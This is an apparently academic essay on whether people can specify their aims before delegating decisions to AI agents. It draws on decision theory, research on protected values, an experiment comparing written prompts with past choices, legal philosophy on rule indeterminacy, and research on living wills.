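Keeney has built a method on the idea that people should work out what they care about before they look at options. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, he calls the usual procedure backward because people notice a problem, find an option or two that might solve it, and only then bring in their values, when they weigh the pros and cons. He argues that options matter only as ways of getting what people value, so someone who begins with the options at hand may never look for a better one. *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of air pollution standards, which officials usually frame in parts per million. If officials asked the people affected what they cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

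The method starts with a wish list, which most people think they have finished within 15 minutes. They then try to double it. Next they look for more values in the constraints they face, the possible consequences and their organisation's mission statement. Finally, they ask why they care about each item. This separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only for what they lead to. For an oil pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to reducing accidents and so saving lives.

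The distinction is useful in a delegation chain. The agent calling the clinic's patients received the instruction "fill every cancelled slot within the hour", which is a means objective. An agent given only this instruction will offer a four o'clock slot to whoever answers the phone first. The director could spot the problem by asking herself why she wants the slots filled, without reading any bookings.

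Contrary to the objection, Keeney also defends something close to governing by goals. He expects an organisation's strategic values to stay quite stable over time, and thinks that managers who spell them out enable employees to make decisions in line with them.

But Keeney's method still uses options. One of his prompts for finding more values asks people what is good or bad about an alternative, real or hypothetical. MIT Sloan Management Review likewise accepts that going back and forth between values and alternatives is useful, so long as values come first. To set priorities among the aims they have listed, Keeney has people make tradeoffs between specific amounts. His example for oil companies is whether to pay $30 million to cut the yearly chance that an offshore platform fails from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

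"Safety comes first" doesn't answer that question. If the money buys one year of extra protection, a manager who says yes is paying $30 billion for each failure avoided. If it buys thirty years, the price is about $1 billion per failure. A manager could reasonably accept one price and refuse the other, and probably wouldn't know the most they would pay without considering some figures. So Keeney agrees with the objection that people need tradeoffs to settle their priorities, but he thinks invented tradeoffs are enough and that people can work through them before there is anything to decide.

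### Limits that people call absolute

Principals often set limits in absolute terms. The director might tell her agents never to move a cancer patient's appointment, whatever the benefit to anyone else. Psychologists call a value protected when its holder refuses to trade any of it for any amount of something else. A protected value seems ideal as an instruction because the agent doesn't have to work out its priority. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) ran seven experiments to test whether people hold these values as absolutely as they say.

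An interviewer first read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest or laying water pipes that contain lead. The students called 57 percent of the actions unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each of these actions, and they could do so for about half. Even then, they changed only about 10 percent of their "unacceptable" answers.

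In a later experiment with a comparison group, people judged eight kinds of harm, and some of them then tried to think of exceptions for only four. Among the harms they had thought about, the share they called absolutely unacceptable fell from 48 to 34 percent. Among the other harms, it rose only from 46 to 47 percent. Thinking of exceptions changed people's minds only about the values those exceptions concerned. If the director relaxes her rule about cancer appointments after imagining an exception, she probably won't reconsider her rule about overtime.

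Baron and Leshner also set protected values against each other. People played a president who had to cut one of two programmes, for example famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. When they had called both programmes untouchable, they still gave one priority in 53 percent of cases, about as often as for programmes they were willing to trade, though they more often said that such choices could always be avoided. In 66 percent of these conflicts, they saw nothing immoral in cutting either programme.

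Small risks had a similar effect. Another group decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, wipe out a wild plant. Some people said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm. Yet they approved it in 43 percent of those cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5 percent when the chance of harm was one in ten. They might have treated one in ten million as zero, so the last experiment varied the amount of harm as well as its likelihood. Both affected people's decisions, even for values they called absolute.

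Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits how people responded to conflicts and small risks better than how they responded when asked for exceptions, since most absolute verdicts did not change when people were asked for them. Some of the people who did change their answers may also have been trying to please the researchers, whose instructions hinted that exceptions existed.

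Taken at face value, the experiments support the weak version of the objection, because people's general statements didn't predict what they would accept in particular cases. They are also further evidence against the strong version, because every case was hypothetical and people made up many of the exceptions themselves. A director could do the same in half an hour, thinking of exceptions to each "never" in her instructions.

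The order of the questions also mattered. In the last experiment, people accepted violations of protected values 36 percent of the time if they judged the cases first, and 18 percent if they first declared which values were absolute. Baron and Leshner found this difficult to interpret, but suggested that people who had just stated a value tried to be consistent with it. If so, a director who writes her rules before judging fifteen patients will match them more closely than if she had seen the patients first, so a close match would be weaker evidence that her rules were complete.

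### Written instructions against past choices

People who delegate to AI agents usually write a prompt, but they could instead hand over a record of their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods for choices between lotteries, where researchers can check an agent's guess against what the person actually picks.

The analysis covered 267 people. They chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and finally made 13 new, similar choices. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received each person's first 13 choices, while another received only the prompt. Both tried to predict the new choices. People could earn real money from the lotteries the agents picked for them, so they had a reason to write carefully.

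The agent given the choices predicted 74 percent of the new ones correctly, and the agent given the prompt predicted 71 percent. The difference is statistically significant but small, less than half a choice out of 13. It looks larger against the baseline, since an agent given no information about the person got 65 percent right. The prompt added six points to that, and the choices added nine. An agent given just two choices did as well as one given a prompt, unless the choices were easy ones, in which one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payout. Two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68 percent.

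To find out why people's prompts did worse, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each person from that person's first 13 choices. An agent given one of these prompts predicted 73 percent of the new choices, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for an agent given the choices themselves. So a written prompt could convey nearly all of the useful information, but people hadn't included it in theirs. Their prompts averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546. People used "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude, which more often used "expected" and "value". The main results held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the prompts GPT wrote were no better than the human ones. With Claude's prompts, GPT predicted 74 percent of the choices.

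The gap was widest for people whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Someone might take a sure prize over an 80 percent chance of a bigger one, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of the bigger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The odds in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so under that theory the preference shouldn't flip. For people who were never inconsistent in this way, the agent with the prompt was almost as accurate as the agent with the choices. With each such inconsistency, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are more complex and harder to describe. Another possibility is that they want different things when they describe and when they choose, as gamblers do when they price one bet higher but choose the other.

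People were also bad at judging which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 percent and prompts for 28 percent, with the rest tied. When Ellis and Huang asked everyone to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56 percent of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which isn't reliably better than chance. So even if the director is sure that her written instruction represents her better than last year's bookings would, her confidence is poor evidence that it does.

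This experiment doesn't test whether people learn what they want by choosing, because everyone wrote their prompt after making the 13 choices, with those choices still in view. If choosing had taught them something about their attitude to risk, they already knew it when they wrote, and both agents could have benefited. The gap mostly reflects the difficulty of putting preferences into words, which is why a better writer working from the same choices could close it.

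Nobody in the experiment was in the position of the director, who wrote her instruction before her agents had booked anyone. Testing the objection would take another group, who wrote their prompts before seeing any lotteries. If their prompts predicted later choices as well as prompts written after choosing, then choosing taught people nothing they could pass on to an agent. If the early prompts did much worse, that would be a reason to make some decisions before delegating the rest, though perhaps only two or three hard ones.

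## Why have theorists of law, policy and design held that cases complete our aims?

Long before anyone delegated choices to AI agents, writers on government, law, ethics and design argued that people cannot complete an aim until they meet the cases it applies to. Their arguments can support either the conclusion that somebody has to complete aims case by case or the conclusion that the principal has to do it. The clinic director could agree with the first conclusion and still never look at a booking, provided that someone else completed her aims in a way she could accept.

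### The official who can't rank values

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) first imagined an official making policy on inflation by the prescribed method. The official lists all the relevant values in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable business profits and the protection of small savings, and works out how much of one is worth giving up for a given amount of another. Then the official compares every possible policy, from abolishing markets to leaving everything to them, and picks the one that scores best.

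Lindblom thought that real officials do something much simpler. They try to keep prices level, bear a few other goals in mind and don't attempt to rank even those. He defended this practice in a later paper, *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), where the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ranking values doesn't settle a choice of policy, because policies offer somewhat more of one value for somewhat less of another.
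2. How much of one value is worth giving up depends on how much of each people already have.
3. People can't judge this until they compare particular policies.
4. So officials choose their values and their policies together.

Lindblom writes that many analysts find it extremely hard to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment unless they are looking at policies that offer different amounts of both. He compares them to a car buyer, who doesn't decide in advance how much speed to give up for status and may not think about beauty at all until there are several cars to choose from.

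The second premise proves less than it seems to. Economists often describe a central bank's aims with a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each combination of inflation and unemployment is. A simple one is

L = (π − 2)² + λ(u − 4)²

where π is inflation, u is unemployment, both are in percent, and λ is the weight on unemployment. If λ is 1, inflation is 3 percent and unemployment is 8 percent, the bank should accept up to four points of extra inflation for each point off unemployment, at least for small changes. With inflation at 8 percent and unemployment at 5, it should accept only a sixth of a point. The acceptable trade changes by a factor of 24, yet one number written in advance covers both situations. A tradeoff can depend on circumstances without anyone having to wait for the circumstances.

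The argument depends on whether people can choose a number like λ without looking at particular policies. Lindblom bases his claim that they can't on his observation of analysts, and he offers no experiment. The students who knew how annoying a noise was but had no settled price for it partly support him. But his analysts only have to consider the policies, and two proposals on paper would be enough for that. Keeney advises the opposite, starting with values, but he also has people settle their priorities by considering specific amounts.

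Lindblom goes further in a footnote. He says that because the policies officials choose define their objectives in complex matters, the rationality of a decision depends mainly on how accurately they predicted its results. On this view, an official who foresees the results correctly cannot pick the wrong policy by their own standards. But in the road safety study, participants favoured different programmes when choosing than when filling in figures. Lindblom's definition would automatically make their choices correct, although nobody knows which answer to trust.

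Henry Rowen, in *Policy Analysis as Heuristic Aid*, agrees that people build their preferences through experience and through learning about facts and consequences, and he denies that their values already exist to be discovered. But he limits this claim to officials facing large, unfamiliar problems, such as whether to build a dam at Tocks Island on the Delaware River. Many people who argued about the dam began convinced that they knew the right thing to do. The inquiry then found other ways to control floods and other sources of water for New Jersey, and it gave a clearer idea of what kinds of recreation the valley would offer with and without a dam. Rowen guesses that many participants learned something about what they wanted, though he doesn't know how much this affected the governors who decided.

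Other officials already have well-defined objectives and only want better ways of meeting them. Rowen thinks analysis can give them a rule for choosing, and that this works best for narrow, recurring questions. Most of the clinic's bookings are like that. Deciding whether to open a second site is more like the dam, and the director probably hasn't delegated it to a booking agent.

### What small steps leave out

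Lindblom's official compares only policies that differ slightly from the present one. The standard objection, made by the political scientist Yehezkel Dror in 1964 and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni in 1967, is that this method favours the status quo.

Lindblom replied in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that a quick succession of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large one. Small changes also provoke less opposition, so governments can make more of them. Hans Blokland defends him similarly in *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, arguing that a preference for marginal changes implies nothing about how fast or in which direction they should proceed.

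That answers a complaint about speed, but small steps can fail even when they are fast. In *Lindblom's lament*, Michael Atkinson (2011) reports the political scientist Ian Lustick's 1980 point that the method suits problems in which more effort steadily brings more results. It does badly where there are thresholds or where the decision can't be divided, as with a large weapons purchase. Suppose the clinic would run better if every department moved to one shared calendar, but worse if only half of them did. A director who judged each department's move separately would stop after the first.

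The objection is more serious for someone who wants to learn what they value. If people form their values by comparing options, they form values only about the options they compare. The director who reads her agents' bookings sees how they weigh hip patients against urgent referrals within this week's ten appointments. However many such bookings she reads, she never sees an option with Saturday appointments, so she may never find out how many of her receptionists' weekends she would trade for shorter queues.

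Lindblom came to share part of this worry. In *Inquiry and Change* (1990), as Atkinson recounts, he complained that governments consider an even narrower range of options than his theory predicts and respond late to pressing problems. He blamed indoctrination, concentrated media, state control of information and social inequality, and hoped that more competition among ideas would help. Atkinson thinks Lindblom underestimated how strongly people and institutions hold on to existing arrangements, in part because so many players can veto a change.

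Lindblom's case for small steps has drawn objections, but Jonathan Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates it from Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning and judges that the criticism has held up well. Someone can accept that officials don't have complete values before they choose without accepting that looking at nearby options is the best way to complete them.

### Vehicles in the park

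A town bans vehicles from its park, and a child arrives with an electric toy car. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that the town's lawmakers may have no view, even an unstated one, about whether the ban applies.

When they made the rule, they had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they decided that peace and quiet was worth keeping those out. They did not decide whether it was worth disappointing children with toy cars. Hart says that lawmakers labour under two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim", and he derives the indeterminacy from the ignorance:

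1. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances.
2. Their aim settles a conflict of interests only for the kinds of case they have considered.
3. So their aim is unsettled for cases they did not foresee.
4. When such a case arises, whoever applies the rule has to choose between the interests, and the choice makes the aim more determinate.

The second premise isn't true of every aim. If a council cared only about noise and wanted nothing louder than 60 decibels, its aim would already settle whether to allow toy cars, even if it had never considered them. Hart's premise holds when an aim consists of a few judgments about familiar examples, joined by a general term such as "peace" or "quality of care". The argument therefore assumes that lawmakers construct their preference about toy cars rather than already having one, an issue the laboratory experiments left partly open.

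Foreseeing a case would also be enough to let drafters settle it. Hart raised the difficulty with an imagined child, and a councillor who thought of toy cars while drafting the rule could have decided then whether to allow them. The argument does show that drafters can't imagine every case. However many they think of, "nature or human invention" will supply others, and imagined cases can't substitute for those because nobody has thought of them.

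Hart says drafters can make a rule predictable by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" for all future cases, so that anything with wheels and a motor counts. Doing so settles those cases "in advance, but also in the dark", and the drafters will have to keep out things they would have been glad to let in. A director who answers every gap in her instructions with a stricter definition likewise risks excluding things she would have wanted.

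Hart thinks that instructing by example also has this difficulty. A father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do likewise hasn't made clear whether it matters which hand the boy uses, or whether the hat may go back on before they leave. Similarly, if a director gives her agents last year's bookings instead of a written rule, they still have to work out which features of those bookings to copy.

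How much this matters depends on the subject. According to Hart, a rule against killing works well in advance, because hardly anything outweighs the protection of life and people can state the exceptions, such as self-defence, fairly simply. With a rule like "take reasonable care", people can't say beforehand how much they would sacrifice to avoid harm, because they don't know what they would be sacrificing. A driver who stops to look before crossing a road usually loses only a few seconds, but the delay could matter if the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. The clinic has instructions of both sorts. "Never give one patient's results to another" needs few exceptions, whereas a rule for ranking hips and tumours could need many.

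Hart's critics thought the cases he treated as easy were harder than he allowed. He had first used the example in a lecture at Harvard, and Lon Fuller (1958) replied to it in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller asked whether the rule forbids it. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Frederick Schauer (2008) takes Fuller's point to be that a rule's language alone never determines the legal outcome. Schauer has elsewhere warned that a striking case can lead judges to make bad rules.

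Fuller may have overstated this, since people can tell that a bus should be turned away without having a theory of parks. But the truck suggests that looking for vague words won't reveal every gap in an instruction. "Never move a cancer patient's appointment" contains no vague words, yet an agent that obeyed it would refuse a patient who asked for a later date because of a funeral.

### Ends that change along the way

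An old view in philosophy holds that none of this could be reasoning about ends. Eugene Garver summarizes the view in a review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*: we deliberate only about means, reason is the slave of the passions, and we can reason about how to pursue our goals but not about which goals to pursue. If that is right, cases can teach the director how to shorten waiting times, but when they change what she wants, they cause the change without giving her a reason for it.

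The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the view behind these maxims. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argues that an end is a foreseen result that helps someone decide what to do now. He calls such results ends-in-view, and says that they "arise and function within action". For example, he says that people threw and shot at things before they had targets, noticed what happened, and later set up targets to make the activity more skilful and interesting. On this account, an aim is a turning point in something a person is already doing. Dewey reasons that people's ends will change as they act, because acting changes which consequences they can foresee.

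This is a plausible description of the way many aims begin. It doesn't follow that people must carry out the activity themselves, because they also learn about its consequences from books, colleagues and monthly tables. Dewey gives the director a reason to stay informed about the results of her instructions, but in his account of ends he doesn't say how much of that information has to come from individual bookings.

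Henry Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, describes more exactly how someone can revise an end by reasoning. He calls this process specification and distinguishes it from deducing an answer from a rule and from finding means to an end. Someone specifies an end by adding details such as when, how or for whom, so that anything that fulfils the narrower end also fulfils the original. The director might narrow "shorten waiting times" to "shorten waiting times for those who have waited longest, unless a doctor has marked another patient urgent". Nobody could deduce the narrower end from the original, and the director now takes it to be her goal, not simply a means to the original one.

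She could have narrowed the goal in many other ways, so Richardson needs a test to tell a good specification from an arbitrary one. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes that people should choose the specification that fits best with all their other ends, and says that trained perception of a situation helps them notice which of those ends are involved. On this argument, general ends don't determine what to do, people can reasonably narrow them only by checking them against their other ends, and particular situations bring those other ends to mind.

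Only the last of these premises involves cases, and Richardson says merely that perceiving the situation helps. A warning or a list of aims was enough to bring to mind many of the ends the business students had missed. Richardson's test therefore supports the weak version of the objection. A harder problem is that two specifications may fit equally well. If they do, looking at a patient's file first doesn't make the director's choice between them any less arbitrary.

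### Designers who find out what they are designing

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), his study of how professionals think while they work, Donald Schön describes an architecture student called Petra who was designing a primary school on an awkward slope. She had begun with six separate classrooms, found them too small to do much with, and joined them in pairs to make L shapes. This put first grade beside second, third beside fourth and fifth beside sixth. She told her teacher that this arrangement was more what she had wanted to do educationally anyway.

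Schön called this kind of thinking reflection-in-action. Designers make a change, notice effects they didn't intend, and then revise both the design and their aims for it. He concluded that designers can't separate setting the problem from solving it. But Petra's "anyway" may mean either that she had always wanted neighbouring grades to mix and recognised this in her drawing, or that she liked the L shapes and found an educational reason for them afterwards. Rowen, citing the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, notes that people come to prefer what they have chosen because they dislike inconsistency. We can't tell from a record of one conversation which of these happened.

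Software engineers had the same argument about specifications, the documents that state what a program must do. In the early 1980s many of them held that a team should complete the specification before writing any of the program. William Swartout and Robert Balzer, in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), gave two reasons why that is impossible:

- The available technology may force a change. A stack is a store in which a program adds and removes items only at the top. Programmers who build one in a block of memory of fixed size may have to limit how many items it holds, though the specification mentioned no limit.
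- The technology may suggest an improvement. Programmers who reuse an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command may find that it accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, and add these to the specification.

Their worked example is the controller for a package router. In the usual version of this problem, packages slide down branching pipes, and the controller sets a switch at each fork so that every package reaches its own bin. But packages slide at unpredictable speeds, and sometimes two come so close together that the controller can't reset the switch between them, so the second goes the wrong way. No controller can meet the specification "Every package must reach its bin", so somebody has to add what should happen to misrouted packages. Releasing packages further apart would reduce the errors but slow the machine, so somebody also has to decide how many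 errors the extra speed is worth.

The stack example shows only that people learn facts. A customer who accepts a limit of a thousand items still wants what they wanted before, but has learned that they can't have all of it. The wild card example is closer to Lindblom's car buyer, since the customer ends up wanting something they hadn't thought of. The router example has elements of both. That packages slide is a fact about the machine, but nobody had a reason to ask how bad a misrouted package was until that fact came up.

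Berry and Wing (1984) suggest another explanation for what Swartout and Balzer noticed. They observe that teams have produced good software both by specifying first and by building a rough prototype first. In both cases, the final program is the team's second careful pass through the problem, and Berry and Wing propose that this second pass may matter more than anything else about either method. If they are right, the director could improve her instruction considerably by writing it, putting it away for a week and writing it again, without seeing any bookings.

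### Who has to do the completing?

Most of the people in these examples are agents. Lindblom's officials act for a public, judges apply rules that a legislature made, and the programmers work for whoever ordered the router. In these texts, agents complete an aim that somebody else gave them, often without that person taking part.

Hart writes "we" throughout, which makes it easy to miss that different people frame the rule and apply it. In his account, we frame the rule about vehicles, we confront the toy car when it arrives, and we make our initial aim more determinate by choosing between the competing interests in the way that "best satisfies us". In practice, councillors frame the rule, and a park keeper or a judge confronts the toy car. The ruling makes the law clearer about toy cars, but the councillors may never hear of it, and their own wishes may be as unsettled as before. In the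 terms used for the clinic, the ruling fixes the effective goal without the principals discovering anything.

Hart describes legislatures that do this deliberately. Where they know that cases will vary too much for a uniform rule, they set a very general standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system of work", and have an administrative body that knows the industry turn it into rules, sometimes after an inquiry and a hearing of both sides. The legislature then governs by goals, and it leaves its aim incomplete because it can't foresee the cases. In the objection, that same inability is the reason for thinking that principals must look at the cases.

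Lindblom has a different way of doing without the principal, who doesn't need a complete set of aims if other people look after whatever is missing. A president might propose an expensive highway programme for defence, less congestion and economic growth, and ignore its effects on toll roads, homes and churches. When the plan reaches Congress, the states and the toll-road authorities speak up for some of the neglected values. Years later, churchmen who notice people out driving on Sundays look for ways to bring them back to church, perhaps without ever connecting the drop in attendance with the highways. *Assessing incrementalism* attributes to Lindblom the view that every important value has a watchdog.

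The objection needs a further premise to get from these arguments to the conclusion that principals must look at decisions themselves. The premise could be that only the principal has the right to settle the matter. That is sometimes true, but legislatures routinely delegate such rights, and nothing in Hart or Lindblom suggests that they can't. Or the premise could be that agents would complete the aim differently from the principal. Richardson supports the objection more than the others do on this second point, because his test requires a specification to fit all of a person's ends, and an agent usually knows only the few that the person wrote down. An agent that has never heard about the director's receptionists can't consider whether a plan for evening appointments would make them resign.

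Much therefore depends on who else sees the decisions. A legislature can let a regulator decide what a "fair rate" is partly because a company that thinks the rate unfair will object, and the legislature can change the law if it dislikes the result. The hip patient doesn't know that the agents passed him over for nine free appointments. Unless somebody tells him or checks on his behalf, he can object only to the wait.

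## What do living wills show about instructions written in advance?

Unlike the hip patient, who can complain about his wait, someone in a coma can't object to a decision, so doctors who want to respect that person's wishes have to go by what they said or wrote earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses the term "advance directive" for instructions about future treatment that people leave while they can still make their own medical decisions. A living will is a directive that lists the treatments its writer would accept or refuse, such as resuscitation or a ventilator. People can also sign a durable power of attorney, which names a surrogate to decide for them. If they have done neither, their relatives usually decide.

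With a living will, the patient is the principal, and the surrogate and doctors are the agents. Most patients write about conditions they have never had, and by the time anyone needs the instructions, the patients can't take part in the decision. If people find out what they want only by facing concrete tradeoffs, living wills should often be wrong about what patients would want.

### Whether the document helps the surrogate

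Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, ran a randomised trial with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each of whom had picked a surrogate, usually a spouse or child. The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. Those in the control group made their predictions without any document. Those in the other four groups first read a directive the patient had completed, which covered particular illnesses in two groups and the patient's values in the other two. In one group of each kind, the surrogates also discussed the directive with the patient.

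Neither kind of directive made surrogates significantly more accurate, with or without a discussion, for any illness or any treatment. In *Enough*, an article urging governments to stop promoting living wills, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) put accuracy in the trial at about 70 percent whether or not surrogates had seen a directive, which is roughly the average they give for all such studies. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reported a median of 71 percent, with individual results ranging from 33 to 100 percent.

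Ditto and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with what patients said they would want in illnesses they were only imagining. Their trial therefore tested whether a directive conveys its writer's present wishes, but it didn't test whether those wishes would stay the same once the writer became ill. The surrogates may also have already known most of what the forms said. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which emergency room doctors who didn't know the patients predicted their wishes better with a living will than without one. In a similar study, seeing the living will didn't improve the predictions of the patients' own primary care doctors. The clinic's booking agents are more like the emergency room doctors, since they know little about the director beyond what she has written, so her instruction may help them more than a living will helps a spouse.

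### How long the preferences last

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 articles that followed people's treatment preferences over time. Only 24 had enough data to calculate how many preferences stayed the same, and in 17 of those, more than 70 percent did. Preferences were generally more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. They were also more stable among people with more education and people who had already planned their care. Refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it.

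A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), seems to contradict this. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of the studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. The share who changed was higher in studies where patients were questioned more often. In the better studies, each extra round of questions added about seven percentage points.

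Some of that increase comes from how Murali and colleagues counted, since they classed a patient as unstable after a single change at any point. Suppose patients have a 15 percent chance of changing their previous answer each time a researcher asks again. After two interviews, 15 percent will have changed at least once. After seven, 1 − 0.85<sup>6</sup>, or 62 percent, will have done so, even though the patients are just as steady. The two reviews may therefore describe much the same behaviour. By either review's figures, a surrogate who relies on an old form will usually follow a preference the patient still holds, but fairly often one the patient has dropped.

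Seriously ill people's preferences are more stable, which fits the objection to governing by goals, since they have faced the situation and healthy people haven't. But Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in a person's health and changes in their preferences. Murali and colleagues did find links with health, mood and understanding of the prognosis, though not always in the same direction. In one of their studies, heart failure patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. It would be odd to describe that shift as discovering what they wanted.

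People can apparently learn from a case without being the patient. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) followed 85 people in Granada for 18 months, and 86 percent kept the same preferences. Going into hospital made no difference to whether people changed their preferences, but a relative's death did.

Writing down broad goals instead of treatments doesn't clearly help either. Murali and colleagues found that patients changed their goals, such as living longer or avoiding pain, about as often as their treatment preferences. The evidence on goals is thin, though, and *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time* found only four studies of general goals. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* is more reassuring. It found that most frail older people continued to rate comfort, independence and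 three other aims as important over six months. But they could rate every aim as important without choosing between them, and a surrogate usually needs to know which one to give up.

### Judging an illness from outside and from inside

People often can't imagine coping with a disability, and say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they had one. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning*, report that people who develop such a condition are often more willing to accept even invasive treatment with limited benefits. They find life in poor health more worth prolonging than they had expected. Fagerlin and Schneider quote the writer Wilfrid Sheed, who had polio and later cancer: "you'd be amazed at how little you're willing to settle for". Some patients instead come to choose comfort over living longer.

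This is better evidence for the objection than anything in the gambling experiments, because a healthy person probably couldn't have written the later preference down. It supports the version of the objection in which people discover their goals only by living with a result, and reading about someone else's ventilator might not be enough.

Yet the preferences people have in the moment don't always last. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study of 18 women in a natural childbirth class. Before labour, the women wanted to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour, they shifted towards avoiding pain, and after the birth they shifted back, with their next child in mind. In another study, people's desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a stay in hospital, then returned almost to its old level within three to six months. A woman who asks for an epidural in labour has faced the tradeoff, but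 that alone doesn't make her preference at that moment truer than the one she held before and after.

### Five things that have to go right

Fagerlin and Schneider argue that living wills can work only if five conditions hold, and that none of them does:

| Condition | Some of the evidence they give |
|---|---|
| People write living wills | About 18 percent of Americans had one |
| They know what they will want | Almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed over periods as short as two years |
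| They can say it clearly | Asked what their living will said, people most often answered that they didn't want to be "a vegetable" |
| The document reaches whoever decides | Only 16 percent of the hospital charts of 182 patients with living wills contained the form |
| Those people understand and follow it | In one study, a quarter of patients received care that conflicted with their living will |

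The clinic director's agents have her instruction in front of them, so she doesn't have the problem of lost or unsigned forms. Her difficulty is knowing what she wants and saying it, and the history of living wills is discouraging on both points. Early living wills were too general to settle much. Their supporters then wrote detailed questionnaires, which required people to decide more than they could understand. Next came the "values history", a long statement of beliefs from which doctors were supposed to infer the answers. Fagerlin and Schneider think each improvement brought back a fault that an earlier one had removed.

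Even a clear instruction can fail if nobody can tell when it applies. Many living wills take effect once the patient is dying, but doctors and families are slow to conclude that a patient is dying. The day before they die, patients with heart failure typically still have an estimated 50 percent chance of living another six months. By the time everyone agrees that a patient is dying, further treatment usually looks pointless, so the living will makes no difference. The director's agents would have the same trouble applying the instruction "If a patient's condition becomes serious, book them first."

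Fagerlin and Schneider recommend durable powers of attorney rather than living wills, because a surrogate knows more when the decision is made than the patient could have known beforehand. This is plausible, but their own finding that surrogates wrongly predict about three in ten of the patient's choices weakens the argument. They also accept that a living will can suit someone whose medical situation is clear, whose crisis is near and whose preferences are strong and specific.

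### What directives still do

Most written preferences stay the same over time. Living wills mainly record refusals of treatment, which Auriemma and colleagues found to be more stable than requests for it. Some people will still change their minds about those refusals after living with the disability.

Directives may also spare families distress. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which living wills reduced the stress of people who had recently withdrawn life support from a relative. In the trial by Ditto and colleagues, discussing the directive made surrogates more comfortable and made them feel that they understood the patient better, at least when the patient had never completed one before. The surrogates' predictions were no better, so Fagerlin and Schneider object that living wills give people false confidence. The objection is fair, since a living will is meant to carry out its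 writer's wishes, but one of those wishes may be to spare the family. A signed directive may comfort a daughter who has to decide about a ventilator, even if she learns nothing new from it.

### Preparing for the decision instead of making it early

Sudore and Fried accept most of the criticism and propose a different aim for planning. Up to 76 percent of patients can't take part in some or all of the decisions at the end of their lives, so somebody has to be ready to decide for them. Doctors should prepare patients and surrogates for those decisions and treat any directive as one piece of information among several. They suggest three steps:

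1. The patient chooses a surrogate and checks that this person is willing.
2. The patient works out what matters most, starting from illnesses they have had or seen, and returns to the question as their health changes.
3. The patient says how much leeway the surrogate has to depart from earlier wishes.

The doctor asks which outcomes the patient hopes for or fears, because patients care more about outcomes than about particular procedures. Someone with lung cancer might refuse a ventilator in advance, then have a sudden episode of heart failure that a few days on a ventilator would fix. A surrogate who knows only about the refusal may turn the ventilator down, but one who knows that the patient dreaded spending their last months on a machine can see that a few days on one is different.

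Leeway matters because surrogates can't always do what the patient asked. Those who couldn't arrange for a relative to die at home, usually because they couldn't provide enough care there, report feeling guilty. Patients can prevent some of this guilt by saying beforehand that the surrogate may depart from their instructions. Sudore and Fried also suggest that doctors ask whether there are any decisions the patient would never want changed.

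Many patients seem to want such an arrangement. In two large American studies that Fagerlin and Schneider discuss, 71 and 78 percent of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), summarizing research from 2005, likewise reports that very few people want the tight control that standard directives imply. These people know that their instructions are incomplete and have decided whom to trust with the rest. For them, an incomplete goal is partly a choice, rather than the defect described in the objection to governing by goals.

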